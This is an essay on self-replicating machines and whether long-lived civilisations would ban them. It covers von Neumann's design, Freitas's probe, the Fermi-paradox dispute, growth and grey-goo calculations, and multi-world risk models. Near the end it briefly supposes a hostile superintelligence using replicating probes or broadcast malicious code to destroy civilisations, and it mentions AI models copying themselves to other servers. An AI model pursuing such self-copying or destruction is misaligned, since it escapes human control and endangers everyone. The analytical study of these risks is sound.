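# Self-Replicating Machines as Existential Threats, and Whether a Long-Lived Culture Would Ban Them

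## What a self-replicating machine is, and how the dispute over banning them began

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, can use materials in its surroundings to build a working copy of itself that can do the same. Living cells do this. No one has yet built a machine that does it from raw materials, though mathematicians have understood the logic since the late 1940s and engineers have sketched designs since the 1950s. Most proposals are for mining and manufacturing in space, where one machine could land on the Moon or an asteroid and its descendants could do work that would otherwise take many launches. A replicating probe is a spacecraft that carries a replicator and builds more spacecraft at each star it reaches. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann.

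Once a self-replicating machine works, its makers need not pay for the copies, but they may be unable to stop them. Since the early 1980s, some scientists have argued that replicators could destroy even a civilisation spread over many stars, and that any civilisation prudent enough to last would refuse to build them. The argument began as a side issue in a dispute about extraterrestrial life.

### Von Neumann's scheme

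Von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication in lectures in 1948 and 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited and published in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He started from an apparent contradiction. Organisms produce others like themselves, and over evolutionary time they have produced more complex ones, but machine tools such as lathes seem to be more complicated than anything they make. A machine that builds another would seem to need a full plan of the other plus rules for carrying out the plan, so each generation ought to be simpler than its parent.

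Self-replication could also lead to an infinite regress. If a machine must hold a complete plan of itself, and the plan is part of the machine, then the plan must include a plan of the plan, and so on.

His design has four parts. A constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions. A controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order. The last part is the description itself, written φ(A + B + C), which he pictured as a long chain of rigid pieces carrying a binary code, much like a punched tape. The complete machine is

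(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

and it reproduces like this:

1. C sets B to work, and B turns the description into two identical descriptions.
2. C sets A to work. A reads one of the descriptions, using it up as it goes, and builds a new A + B + C from loose parts.
3. C ties the remaining description to the new machine and cuts the pair free.

This design avoids the regress because the description covers only A, B and C. The description need not include itself, since B copies it without interpreting it, as a photocopier copies a page. The machine uses the same chain once as instructions and once as plain data. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, identify this double use as the key to avoiding the paradox. They add that molecular biologists later found the same arrangement in cells, where ribosomes build, the enzyme DNA polymerase copies,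 regulatory molecules control, and DNA is the description. The match is loose because cells have further complications.

Von Neumann expected a different complaint, that he had defined the machine in terms of itself. He answered that he had specified A, B and C completely, for any target, before choosing A + B + C as the target.

According to Burks's notes on the lectures, the sequence above keeps the number of complete replicators at one, because the parent passes its last description to the offspring and has none left to build from. If B makes three descriptions instead of two, parent and offspring are both complete and the population can double.

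The scheme also allows for useful work and inherited change. If the description includes any other machine D, each cycle produces a D as well as a copy. A random fault in A, B or C will usually stop reproduction, but a fault in the part of the description that covers D gives a working offspring with an altered D, which it passes on. Von Neumann counted inherited change as a merit because it distinguishes real self-reproduction from the growth of a crystal.

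Von Neumann did not attempt the engineering. His automaton floats among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, and he set the question of energy aside for later. He admitted that by assuming the parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. His rough guess was that a machine would need millions of simple parts before it could make something as complex as itself. A later version, unfinished at his death in 1957, replaced the floating parts with a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. The grid made the logic easier to treat rigorously but was even less like building a machine from rock and metal.

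A replicator only needs to be able to build itself, but his constructor could build any machine that its stock of parts allowed, given a description. Freitas and Merkle quote the researcher Barry McMullin, who considers such universality absurd overkill if the aim is only self-replication.

### Which machines the argument concerns

People use the word "self-replicating" for machines with very different abilities. A full replicator uses rock, ice or other materials it finds to build a second machine that can do the same. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, defines the requirement as closure of matter, energy and information. The machine must make all its parts from materials it can find. It must collect at least as much energy as the whole cycle uses, including the energy for mining and for building the next power supply. It must also carry, or be able to work out, all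 the instructions.

Most machines called self-replicating need outside help to copy themselves. Von Neumann's automaton needed a stock of finished parts. The RepRap, a desktop 3D printer, prints many of its own plastic pieces, but a person has to supply the rest and assemble the printer. The help can also be information. Freitas and Merkle describe a variant of a lunar factory that would copy its own hardware while workers on Earth ran much of the operation by remote control. In all these cases, whoever provides the help can stop the copying by withholding it.

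A growing factory differs slightly from a self-replicating machine because it can enlarge a single installation without producing separate copies. The best-known example comes from a 1980 NASA summer study, which the National Space Society's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* reproduces. The team imagined placing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, with access only to local resources and established processing methods, and asked whether it could perform every function needed for production, replication and growth. The distinction is small in practice, though, because a factory that can make all its own parts can presumably make another seed.

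Software copies itself far more easily. A quine is a program that prints its own text, and Ellery points out that it has von Neumann's structure, with a block of data that the program both copies and acts on. But a quine, a computer virus or an AI model that copies itself to another server needs a computer that somebody has already built, so it cannot multiply beyond the hardware available.

The dispute over bans concerns full replicators, above all replicating probes, and growing factories that could send out seeds. It also covers microscopic replicators, if anyone can make them. Machines that need supplied parts and programs that run on existing computers are excluded unless they gain control of a factory that can make all the parts needed for replication, including its own. A ban here means a rule that no one may build replicators at all. Licensing them, or capping the number of copies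 or generations, is a weaker measure and needs separate arguments.

### Freitas's probe of 1980

A few writers speculated about replicating probes in the late 1970s. According to Freitas and Merkle, the first quantitative engineering analysis was Robert Freitas's own, made in 1979 and 1980. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) started from Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of an uncrewed fusion-powered ship that would fly past Barnard's star without stopping. Unlike Daedalus, a replicating probe has to stop at its destination and bring a factory with it.

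Both requirements make Freitas's ship, REPRO, enormous. Its mass when fuelled is 10.7 million tonnes, compared with about 54,000 for Daedalus. All but about 560,000 tonnes of REPRO's mass is fuel. The ship fires its engines for four years to reach 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years, and takes about four more to slow down. It then enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne package called the SEED.

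The SEED spends 500 years turning itself into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. Nearly everything it makes is more of itself, so it grows exponentially, at about 1.3 per cent a year, and doubles roughly every 52 years while materials and energy last. The factory then reorganises itself and spends another 500 years building one new REPRO, so the first offspring leaves about a thousand years after the parent arrives. After that, the factory can build another copy every 500 years, according to Valdes and Freitas (1980), *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*.

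Thirteen kinds of robot do the work. Miners dig, Chemists extract elements from the ore, Metallurgists make alloys, Fabricators make parts, Assemblers join them, and Wardens make repairs. Balloon-borne Aerostats separate helium-3 and deuterium from the giant planet's atmosphere for fuel. About 21 of them must be working at any time, and since Freitas expected each to last about 19 years, the factory must build 560 over the whole period.

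The ore figures are the most instructive because they show what depending on local materials requires. To produce 560,000 tonnes of ship, the Chemists must process 3,860 kilograms of moon rock every second for 500 years. Molybdenum accounts for 2,540 of those kilograms because the engines need a lot of it and rock contains very little.

Freitas claimed only that REPRO was plausible. He wrote that it was not a set of blueprints, and that its feasibility was unknown because nobody had done a detailed study of a ship that size. He assumed roughly a tenfold improvement on the space and manufacturing technology of his day. He had no specified materials for more than half of the ship's mass apart from fuel, so he estimated the mix of elements in that portion from what the United States consumed each year between 1972 and 1976. His numbers are good enough to show that the masses, energies and times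 are not absurd, but they leave open whether 443 tonnes of machinery could make every component of itself.

### How far the engineering has come

Ellery's laboratory at Carleton University in Ottawa has been working on that gap. Its premise is that robots are electric motors controlled by electronics, so a machine that could print both from local rock could make all the rest. The group has 3D-printed a prototype direct-current motor with wound coils. It has also melted aluminium alloy directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing metal and insulation together. In a simple demonstration, an earlier printed motor with printed gears drove two jointed panels that assembled themselves.

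Electronics are the hard part because making silicon chips takes purity and process control that would be very difficult to reproduce on an asteroid. Ellery therefore proposes vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials and modest conditions. When he wrote, his group had not yet printed the tubes, and its motor still needed some assembly by hand, so the word "imminent" in his title is optimistic.

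Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein of the Initiative for Interstellar Studies took the other approach to the problem in a 2021 concept design. Their probe would copy about 70 per cent of its own mass using current and near-term technology. The first probes would carry a stock of finished parts for the rest, including microchips and solar cells. NASA's lunar team had considered a similar compromise forty years earlier, with chips shipped from Earth. The probes could no longer replicate once the stock ran out, so by the definition above the Borgue and Hein probe is a partial replicator.

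Matter closure has been partly achieved for structures and motors but not yet for computing hardware. Cells prove that full closure is possible in principle, but this record suggests that the last few per cent of the parts list could take longer than everything before it.

### Existential threats and long-lived cultures

The case for a ban depends on how bad the worst outcome would be, and the usual terms for describing that come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It reserves the term "existential risk" for disasters that are both global and terminal, meaning those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." This excludes a conventional world war, which humanity could endure, and a genocide that wiped out one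 people, which would be terminal but local.

His list included replicators from the start. He imagined bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and eat up the biosphere. He roughly ranked sudden disasters by how likely they were to cause extinction, mainly as a basis for discussion, and put the deliberate release of such machines first. Accidental release, usually called grey goo, came sixth because careful engineering could do much to prevent it.

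Bostrom's definition refers to life from Earth. The dispute over replicators concerns any civilisation, so an existential threat here is something that could end a civilisation or permanently destroy its long-term prospects. This change makes little difference for a society on one planet, but a threat to a society on a thousand planets must be much larger to qualify, because the loss of one entire world would be a local disaster.

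Bostrom also held that a risk exists whenever people cannot rule out the bad outcome with the knowledge they have. The first atomic test qualified, in his view, because some of those involved feared it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know it could not have. By that standard, replicators can count as a threat well before anyone shows that a dangerous one can be built. The standard does not settle how much a civilisation should give up to avoid the threat.

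A long-lived culture is a technological civilisation that has lasted, or plans to last, many thousands of years or more. Such cultures matter to the dispute because they are the most likely to build self-replicating machines, but also have a long future to lose. Ronald Bracewell, the radio astronomer who proposed interstellar messenger probes in 1960, thought a long-lived civilisation might see a point in sending them if the journey took only a small fraction of its expected lifetime, according to the website Centauri Dreams. Freitas's design requires similar patience, because its first offspring would not depart for a thousand years.

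### Hart, Tipler, Sagan and Newman

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart published a short argument based on what he called Fact A, that no beings from other worlds are on Earth now. He considered four explanations: travel between the stars is impossible, extraterrestrials have chosen not to come, they have not had time to get here, or they came once and left. Hart found none of these convincing and concluded that extraterrestrials do not exist.

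Hart's travellers were living colonists, but in a 1980 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*, the physicist Frank Tipler replaced them with self-replicating machines. The biologist Ornstein observed in a reply, *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), that this avoided both the cost of keeping humanoid colonists alive and their fragility. A civilisation would have to pay only for the first few probes, enough to be sure that one of them reproduced in another system, and the descendants would visit every other star at no further expense. Tipler allowed 300 million years for them to cover the whole galaxy, a small part of its age, so the probes should already be here. Since nobody has found any, he argued, no other civilisation has ever been able to send them. Readers often credit him with inventing the replicating probe, but Freitas's analysis came first, and Freitas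 and Merkle report that Tipler acknowledged 13 years later that he had omitted it.

The argument reached a wider public in April 1981, when *Physics Today* printed a version of it. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, his answer to critics, Tipler (1982) described that version as a summary of his journal articles. Letters followed, and by the middle of 1982 the newsletter *Science Frontiers* was summarising the exchange under the heading *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982). The warning therefore seems to have been in circulation before its most famous statement.

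That statement came in 1983 from the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman. They called Tipler's position solipsist because it made humanity the only technological species in the galaxy. If replicators multiply as readily as Tipler's argument requires, Sagan and Newman reasoned, they would go on to consume the galaxy's matter, and intelligent species would foresee this. Prudent civilisations would therefore not build such probes and would try to destroy any they found. On this view, the absence of probes is compatible with a galaxy that has many technological civilisations.

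Tipler's argument required just one civilisation, anywhere in the galaxy and at almost any time in its history, to launch a few probes, so Sagan and Newman had to argue that every civilisation capable of launching them would refrain, or that any probes launched would be reliably destroyed. Both sides also assumed that replicators multiply quickly. The faster they multiply, the more surely they should have arrived by now, and the stronger the reason never to build one.

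## How fast replicators could spread

Suppose that a replicator takes a time T to build one copy, after which parent and copy both carry on copying. After a time t, one machine has become

N = 2^(t/T)

machines. T is the doubling time, and the law holds only while every machine can get materials and energy. Ten doublings multiply the population by about a thousand and 20 by about a million, so the size of the supply makes surprisingly little difference. A supply a thousand times larger lasts for only ten more doublings.

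### Sagan and Newman's calculation

Sagan and Newman applied this law to the whole galaxy. About 150 doublings would turn one gram of replicator into 1.4 × 10^45 grams, close to the galaxy's mass of roughly 2 × 10^45 grams, including dark matter. If each doubling takes 7,000 to 13,000 years, all 150 would take one to two million years, around a ten-thousandth of the galaxy's age.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, restates the argument as 150 generations over roughly a million years, ending in about 10^47 probes that then cannibalise each other. The number of probes must be wrong. One probe doubling 150 times gives 10^45, and 10^47 probes would outweigh the galaxy about fifty times even if each weighed only a gram. The calculation makes sense only if it describes total mass and starts from a very small machine. A heavier machine would need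 fewer doublings to reach the same total mass. Freitas's REPRO, at 10.7 million tonnes, would need about 107.

The doubling time, T, is much less certain than the mass. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), Sagan and Newman chose a far higher replication rate than Tipler had, and their conclusion depends on it. The formula also ignores distance, and changing T can't fix that.

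### Copies cannot outrun their ships

The first few copies find unused asteroids close by. Later ones find that other probes have got there first, and eventually only the probes at the edge of the occupied region have anywhere new to go. If that edge moves outwards at a steady speed v, through space with n stars per cubic light year, the number of occupied systems can be no more than

N = (4/3)πn(vt)^3

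which grows with the cube of time. The galaxy is also flat. Once the occupied region is wider than the disc is thick, it can spread only sideways, and the limit becomes πnh(vt)^2, where h is the thickness of the disc. Growth then follows the square of time.

Ellery puts the local density at 0.004 stars per cubic light year and the thickness of the habitable part of the galactic disc at close to 2,000 light years. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would take a century to make a hop of ten light years. If it could then build the next probe instantly, an unchecked population would double every 100 years.

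| Years since launch | Probes, by plain doubling | Stars the ships could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 17,000 |
| 1,600 | 66,000 | 69,000 |
| 3,000 | 1.1 billion | 450,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^30 | 17 million |
| 100,000 | 10^301 | 2.5 billion |

After about 1,600 years, the formula gives more occupied stars than the ships could have reached, so it no longer works for counting them. From then on, the doubling time lengthens as the expansion ages. To double the number of occupied systems in a flat disc, the edge has to move 41 per cent further out, which takes about 4,000 years when the expansion is 10,000 years old and 41,000 years when it is 100,000 years old.

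Building time still matters, because it slows the edge. Ellery assumes a probe copies itself within a few years, so his probes cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years in about a million years. REPRO needs a thousand years to launch its first offspring. With ten-light-year hops, its descendants would average less than 1 per cent of the speed of light and take 11 million years to cross. Hops of 100 light years would cut that to two million years, because the probes would stop less often.

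The same geometry casts doubt on some well-known generation counts. Ellery calculates that 24 generations would be enough for the galaxy. Each probe makes two others, and he adds up the populations of all the generations to get 424 billion probes. If parents keep working after they reproduce, the population triples each generation and his sum counts the parents repeatedly. The correct total is then about 282 billion, though one more generation would more than make up the difference. Distance is a bigger problem, because the probes would have to average more than 4,000 light years a hop to cross the galaxy in 24 generations. With ten-light-year hops, crossing it would take 10,000 successive copyings, which gives copying errors far more chances to build up.

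Sagan and Newman's 150 generations come closer to working. Each would have to cover nearly 700 light years, which would take a ship almost 7,000 years at a tenth of light speed. If the whole spread takes one million years, that leaves practically no time for building anything. If it takes two million, about half the time is left for building.

### Losses on the way

The estimates so far assume that every probe arrives in working order, but there is little evidence about how likely that is. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) notes that engineers have only about 50 years of data on machine longevity, mainly from the Voyager spacecraft, which have survived by using spare systems and switching off instruments. A slow probe might travel for tens of thousands of years, and its repair equipment would age along with everything else on board. In that time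 radiation damages metals, solder joints slowly diffuse into their surroundings, and thin whiskers of tin or zinc can grow and short out circuits.

Faster ships have less time to decay on the way, but they hit anything in their path harder. The astronomer Drake (1985) discussed the suggestion that undiscovered interstellar particles, perhaps a centimetre across, could destroy a craft moving at a few per cent of light speed. Studies of meteors did not support the idea.

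Some writers have claimed that probes must fail after a certain number of generations, so their descendants would only ever explore a small part of the galaxy. Ashworth (2022) re-examined that claim in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, considering growth rates, propulsion, the size of the economy that has to seed each new system, and the motives of whoever launches the probes. Ellery cites the paper for the condition that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

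If each factory launches m probes in its lifetime and a fraction p of them build working factories, the population grows when mp is greater than one. REPRO's factory could launch six probes in 3,500 years, so it would more than replace itself even if four in five failed. The growth condition assumes that probes fail independently, but a design flaw that every copy inherits could stop them all at once.

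Destroying most of the probes would only slow runaway replication. To halt it, defenders would have to keep the average number of successful offspring per probe below one.

### Why the filling times differ so much

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, quotes a range of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the galaxy, from three earlier papers. Hart's figure is lower, at 650,000 years. Most of the variation comes from the assumed travel speed, and some from how long the travellers wait between trips.

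Hart's 650,000 years is the time ships at a tenth of light speed need to cover 65,000 light years without stopping, so it is best read as a lower limit at that speed. Tipler's 300 million years implies an average speed of only about 100 kilometres a second across the full width of the galaxy, including stops. In his scheme, as quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?*, each probe's copies head for the stars nearest to it. The probes therefore spread outward as a front, and the total time depends on that slow average speed.

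Greg Matloff's 2022 estimate of 18 million years assumes that probes wait until another star passes within about a light year and then cross to it, according to Centauri Dreams. A star like the Sun has such an encounter roughly every 500,000 years. If the number of occupied systems doubles with each encounter, it reaches 68.7 billion after 36 doublings, or 18 million years.

This calculation uses the growth law without accounting for geometry, and its result of 18 million years is too short. Matloff's faster probes, which use thin aluminium sails and a close pass of the Sun, might reach 300 kilometres a second. Flying non-stop for 18 million years, they would cover 18,000 light years, less than a fifth of the galaxy's width, and these probes spend nearly all their time waiting. Matloff conceded that some encounters would be between stars that already had probes, but in a region that had been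 filling up for millions of years, most would be. Waiting also gains little, because at that speed a probe could reach a star four light years away in about 4,000 years without waiting.

Probes flying at a steady 300 kilometres a second would cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, plus building time. So Matloff is still right on the broader point that even very slow ships could cross the galaxy in the time available.

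Living settlers could take much longer to spread than probes. According to Drake's summary, Newman and Sagan modelled interstellar colonisation in 1981 as something like the diffusion of a gas. In models of this kind, colonists move on because their home system is filling up, so the rate of spread depends on how fast each colony grows. Probes need not wait for a population to grow. Ellery argues that they would search outwards systematically, limited only by the supply of materials.

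### Reaching every star and consuming every star

All of these times are for reaching stars, except Sagan and Newman's, which is for consuming them, a far bigger job. Wiley estimates that exploring the galaxy takes about as many copies as there are stars, roughly 10^11. Even if every copy were as heavy as REPRO with full tanks, the fleet would weigh 10^21 kilograms, about as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. Turning the galaxy's mass into REPROs would take about 10^32 copies.

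Fast expansion therefore need not be destructive. Ellery explains that a probe needs so little from each system that the number of machines the system could support never limits it. The probe takes enough material for a few offspring and sends them on. Machines would consume the system only if they stayed and kept copying themselves long after they had enough for the next launch. That would be runaway replication, unless their makers had intended it.

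Freitas objected along these lines in 1983. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, he grants that observations might rule out civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative" technology, but argues that present-day astronomers would be unable to see or recognise most others, including most of those that expand between the stars. His objection counts against the replication rates that both sides of the original dispute assumed. Tipler needed enough copies to reach every star, and Sagan and Newman needed enough to use up the matter around those stars, but the number of copies a probe makes before it stops is a design choice, which neither side could infer from the fact that a machine can replicate.

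The Sun's composition and gravity are also obstacles. The Sun holds more than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass, and about 98 per cent of the Sun is hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for building machines. Lifting all that gas out against the Sun's gravity would take the Sun's entire light output for tens of millions of years. Replicators could do it in Sagan and Newman's one or two million years only if they had a much stronger source of power than starlight, such as fusing the hydrogen themselves.

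Planets are far easier to take apart than stars. The same sunlight, if machines could collect all of it, carries enough energy to take the Earth apart in about a week. Collecting it would require a huge number of machines, which replicators could make by copying themselves. A runaway population might well strip a system of its planets and asteroids and leave the star burning. It could send out ships before it finished, so the destruction could follow close behind the exploring edge. At a tenth of light speed, that edge would cover 100 light years in a thousand years.

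### Grey goo

On a single planet, distances are short, so the formula can hold for longer. The best-known illustration, from the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, is a microscopic replicator that floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there are more than 68 billion replicators. Matloff spread the same number of doublings over 18 million years. Drexler's replicators would outweigh the Earth within two days if the chemicals did not run out long before then.

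Drexler worried about replicators that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Tough artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Bostrom lists this scenario as "grey goo", though Drexler noted that the machines need not be grey or gooey.

Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, was the first attempt to calculate how fast replicators could consume the ecosystem, which the paper calls "ecophagy". Freitas began with the worst case. The simplest machine capable of ecophagy might have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds, about ten times as fast as the quickest bacteria. Living things contain about 5 × 10^15 kilograms of matter, of which 23 per cent is carbon, the main ingredient of the diamond-like machines Freitas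 considered. If nothing else limited their growth, the descendants of a single replicator would use up all that carbon in a little over two hours, or about three if each copy had to be complete before it could start work.

Rock would be nearly useless to replicators because it supplies too little energy. They need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery, while the natural radioactivity of the crust supplies less than a millionth of a watt. Living matter is unusual in providing both carbon and energy, so grey goo would threaten the biosphere but not the planet itself. It might also run short of minor ingredients such as sulphur. Existing designs need so much sulphur, relative to the available supply, that gathering it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

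Distance also limits how fast replicators could spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about 30 days to spread around the world from a single site, six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites, and 40 minutes from a million. A laboratory accident would start from one site, so the fastest spread would require a deliberate attack.

### The heat limit

Waste heat is harder to get around. With foreseeable methods, building a kilogram of such machinery would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by warming up and radiating more of it into space. Freitas set the two sides equal:

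replicator heat + absorbed sunlight = 4πR²εσθ^4

Here R is the Earth's radius, θ is the surface temperature, ε measures how well the surface radiates, and σ is a physical constant. For any temperature, the formula gives the most heat the replicators can release each second, which limits how fast they can work.

Freitas found that replicators would take about 20 months to convert the biosphere if they warmed the planet by no more than about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection. But in his detailed results, the final doubling alone takes that long. By his own rule, the earlier heat-limited doublings together take about as long again, so the whole conversion would take over three years.

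Once the heat limit applies, growth changes from exponential to linear. The whole population can add only a fixed mass each day, however many replicators there are, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas worked through a case in which replicators copy themselves in 100 seconds and are allowed to heat the surface to 27°C. If they can spread fast enough, they reach 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of all living matter, in about two hours, but the remaining 17 doublings take seven months.

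This is why he thought an outbreak could be detected early. By the same equation, 100-second replicators would be giving off enough heat to cause 4°C of warming when they had consumed only about two-millionths of the biosphere, though the oceans would delay the rise in temperature. He found that replicators feeding on frozen methane on the seabed could also be detected early. Existing instruments could pick up their heat when they weighed 20,000 tonnes worldwide, less than a billionth of the carbon available to them.

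Replicators that worked slowly enough could avoid detection by their heat. But Freitas estimated that an outbreak would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year to outpace plant regrowth. At the upper rate, it would finish in about ten years and, by his equation, warm the planet by only around 0.6°C. That warming alone might not reveal the outbreak, but the loss of a tenth of the world's vegetation every year would be hard to miss, and Freitas recommended constant ecological monitoring.

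The calculation has two weak points. The first is its figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler thought a thousandth of that might be possible in theory, in which case the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things. No known design comes close, and natural photosynthesis uses about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it fixes. The second weak point is that heat limits only replicators that need to stay cool or hidden. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, machines that heated the surface to the boiling point of water could complete the last doubling in 12 days.

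So the heat limit stretches the worst case from hours to weeks or months, which is enough time for a warning but perhaps not for inventing a defence. Freitas and Merkle report that the 2000 study concluded countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. A society that began that work only when the temperature rose would probably be too late.

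## Why replicators could destroy a civilisation that other disasters could not

An asteroid impact, a large enough war or a bad enough disease could end a civilisation confined to one planet. If it had settled a thousand planets, some of them would survive any of these. According to the argument that replicators threaten even such a civilisation, the threats that remain are those that travel, multiply or act everywhere at once. Replicators travel and multiply, so they would be among the few existential threats that an advanced civilisation still faced.

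### How much safety extra worlds provide

Suppose that each world has a 10 per cent chance of destruction in any century. If ten worlds have independent fates, the chance that all ten fall in the same century is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, give the general rule for anything that can keep N copies of itself:

chance of losing every copy = µ^N

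Here µ is the chance of losing any one copy in a given period. The rule assumes that survivors replace lost copies quickly, so it applies to a civilisation only if it resettles a dead world well before the next disaster.

Ten worlds would still all eventually be destroyed, because a fixed risk adds up to near certainty over a long enough time. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that a civilisation can have some chance of lasting for ever if it keeps adding worlds, even very slowly. With µ at 10 per cent, it needs one more world each time its age grows a little less than tenfold.

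Nearly all of this safety comes from the worlds' risks being independent. If five of the ten worlds circle the same unstable star and would die together, they count as one world. The chance of losing everything is then 0.1^6, or one in a million, which is ten thousand times higher than if all ten were independent.

### A threat common to every world

If a disaster could also destroy all ten worlds together, with a chance of one in a million per century, it would be ten thousand times as likely as losing all ten separately, and would make up almost all of the remaining risk. An eleventh world would cut the chance of losing every world separately by 90 per cent, but the total risk by less than a hundredth of one per cent. Sandberg and Armstrong expected common threats to dominate in practice, and saw no benefit in adding more copies once they did.

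Extra worlds could even make things worse if any one of them could start a disaster that destroyed them all. JordanStone (2025) argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a civilisation with millions of independent star systems would almost inevitably trigger such a disaster. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple model in which each world has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every world.

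| Worlds | Chance that all fall separately | Chance that one of them destroys all | Total per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | 1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

With these numbers the safest size is six worlds. Ord described the model as overly simple and its numbers as arbitrary, but other numbers would give the same pattern, in which extra worlds soon stop adding safety but continue to add possible culprits. If a civilisation had 100 billion settled systems and wanted to keep the total risk to 1 per cent a century, each system's chance of causing the disaster would have to be about one in ten trillion. Ord suspected that the number of separately governed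 systems matters more than the number of people, since a well-run system may be able to restrain its most reckless citizens.

Having more potential culprits makes an attempt to destroy a civilisation with replicators more likely, but it does not change whether an attempt could work. If good defences can always stop replicators, every attempt will fail. JordanStone's own guess was a 75 per cent chance that replicators could end a galactic civilisation, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that they could not. JordanStone's conclusion that the chance of such a disaster is effectively 100 per cent over a long enough time therefore does not follow.

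### Other threats to a spread-out civilisation

Asteroids, volcanoes and climate disasters no longer threaten a civilisation's existence once it has self-sufficient settlements on several planets. The same is true of supernovae and stellar flares once it has settled enough stars, far enough apart. A few other possible existential threats remain, and some of them would need replicators to do their damage.

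Space may be in a state that is stable only until something disturbs it. If so, a strong enough disturbance could cause vacuum decay, creating a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. Nobody could see it coming or stop it. Bostrom thought such an accident in a particle accelerator seemed impossible according to the best current theories, and cosmic rays already collide at far higher energy densities than accelerators reach.

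JordanStone put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50 per cent. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, objected that this figure came from a survey about whether vacuum decay could happen in principle, and that the respondents thought it much less likely that technology could trigger it. JordanStone replied that advanced enough technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden gave a black hole of 10^100 kilograms as a counterexample. Physicists can predict how one would behave, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms to make it from.

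Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might multiply, as replicators do, by converting ordinary matter on contact. It could not steer, so fragments thrown off a converted planet would mostly drift through empty space, whereas a replicating probe heads for the next star.

A hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have a separate origin but might also use replicators. To destroy settlements around many stars, it would have to act at each of them, and replicating probes would be an obvious way to get there. It could also send a message. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, describes the idea of an alien AI that broadcasts malicious code, or plans for a bomb disguised as something useful. Such a signal would travel at the speed of light and rely on the victims' own computers and factories, so a ban on replicators would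 not stop it.

War between settlements usually takes more resources as the number of targets grows. JordanStone observes that almost any weapon able to destroy one star system could end a galactic civilisation if someone used it millions of times. Normally someone would have to build and aim all those weapons, but an attacker with replicators would only have to build the first few, which would then build the rest. A general war in which every settlement had a well-armed enemy could do the same damage without replicators, but it would take a great many people to start one.

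A government, doctrine or piece of essential software that every settlement relied on could fail in all of them, without any use of weapons. Bostrom's list of existential risks included a repressive or misguided world government that lasted for ever and prevented humanity from realising most of its potential. Distance gives some protection, because settlements 100 light years apart must wait 200 years for a reply and will probably develop independently. But that independence also gives each settlement its own chance to build a dangerous replicator.

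Replicators could also ruin a civilisation's prospects without attacking anyone. Bostrom described a race to colonise space in which selection favours replicators that devote all their resources to sending out more probes. The winners could consume resources that a civilisation might have put to better use, and he thought such a race might be impossible to stop once it began.

This list covers only the dangers someone has thought of, and JordanStone assumed that more than half were missing. Replicators stand out among the known ones because they need no new physics and because a single group could choose to release them, after which they would continue without further help.

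### Deliberate release

A berserker is a replicating probe that destroys life or civilisations, by design or by malfunction. The name comes from stories that Fred Saberhagen began publishing in the 1960s. The encyclopedia article *Berserker (novel series)* describes the machines as doomsday weapons left over from a war between two alien species, with bases that can build more and deadlier machines as needed. Berserkers could be released deliberately, and the next section covers whether a harmless probe could also become one through copying errors.

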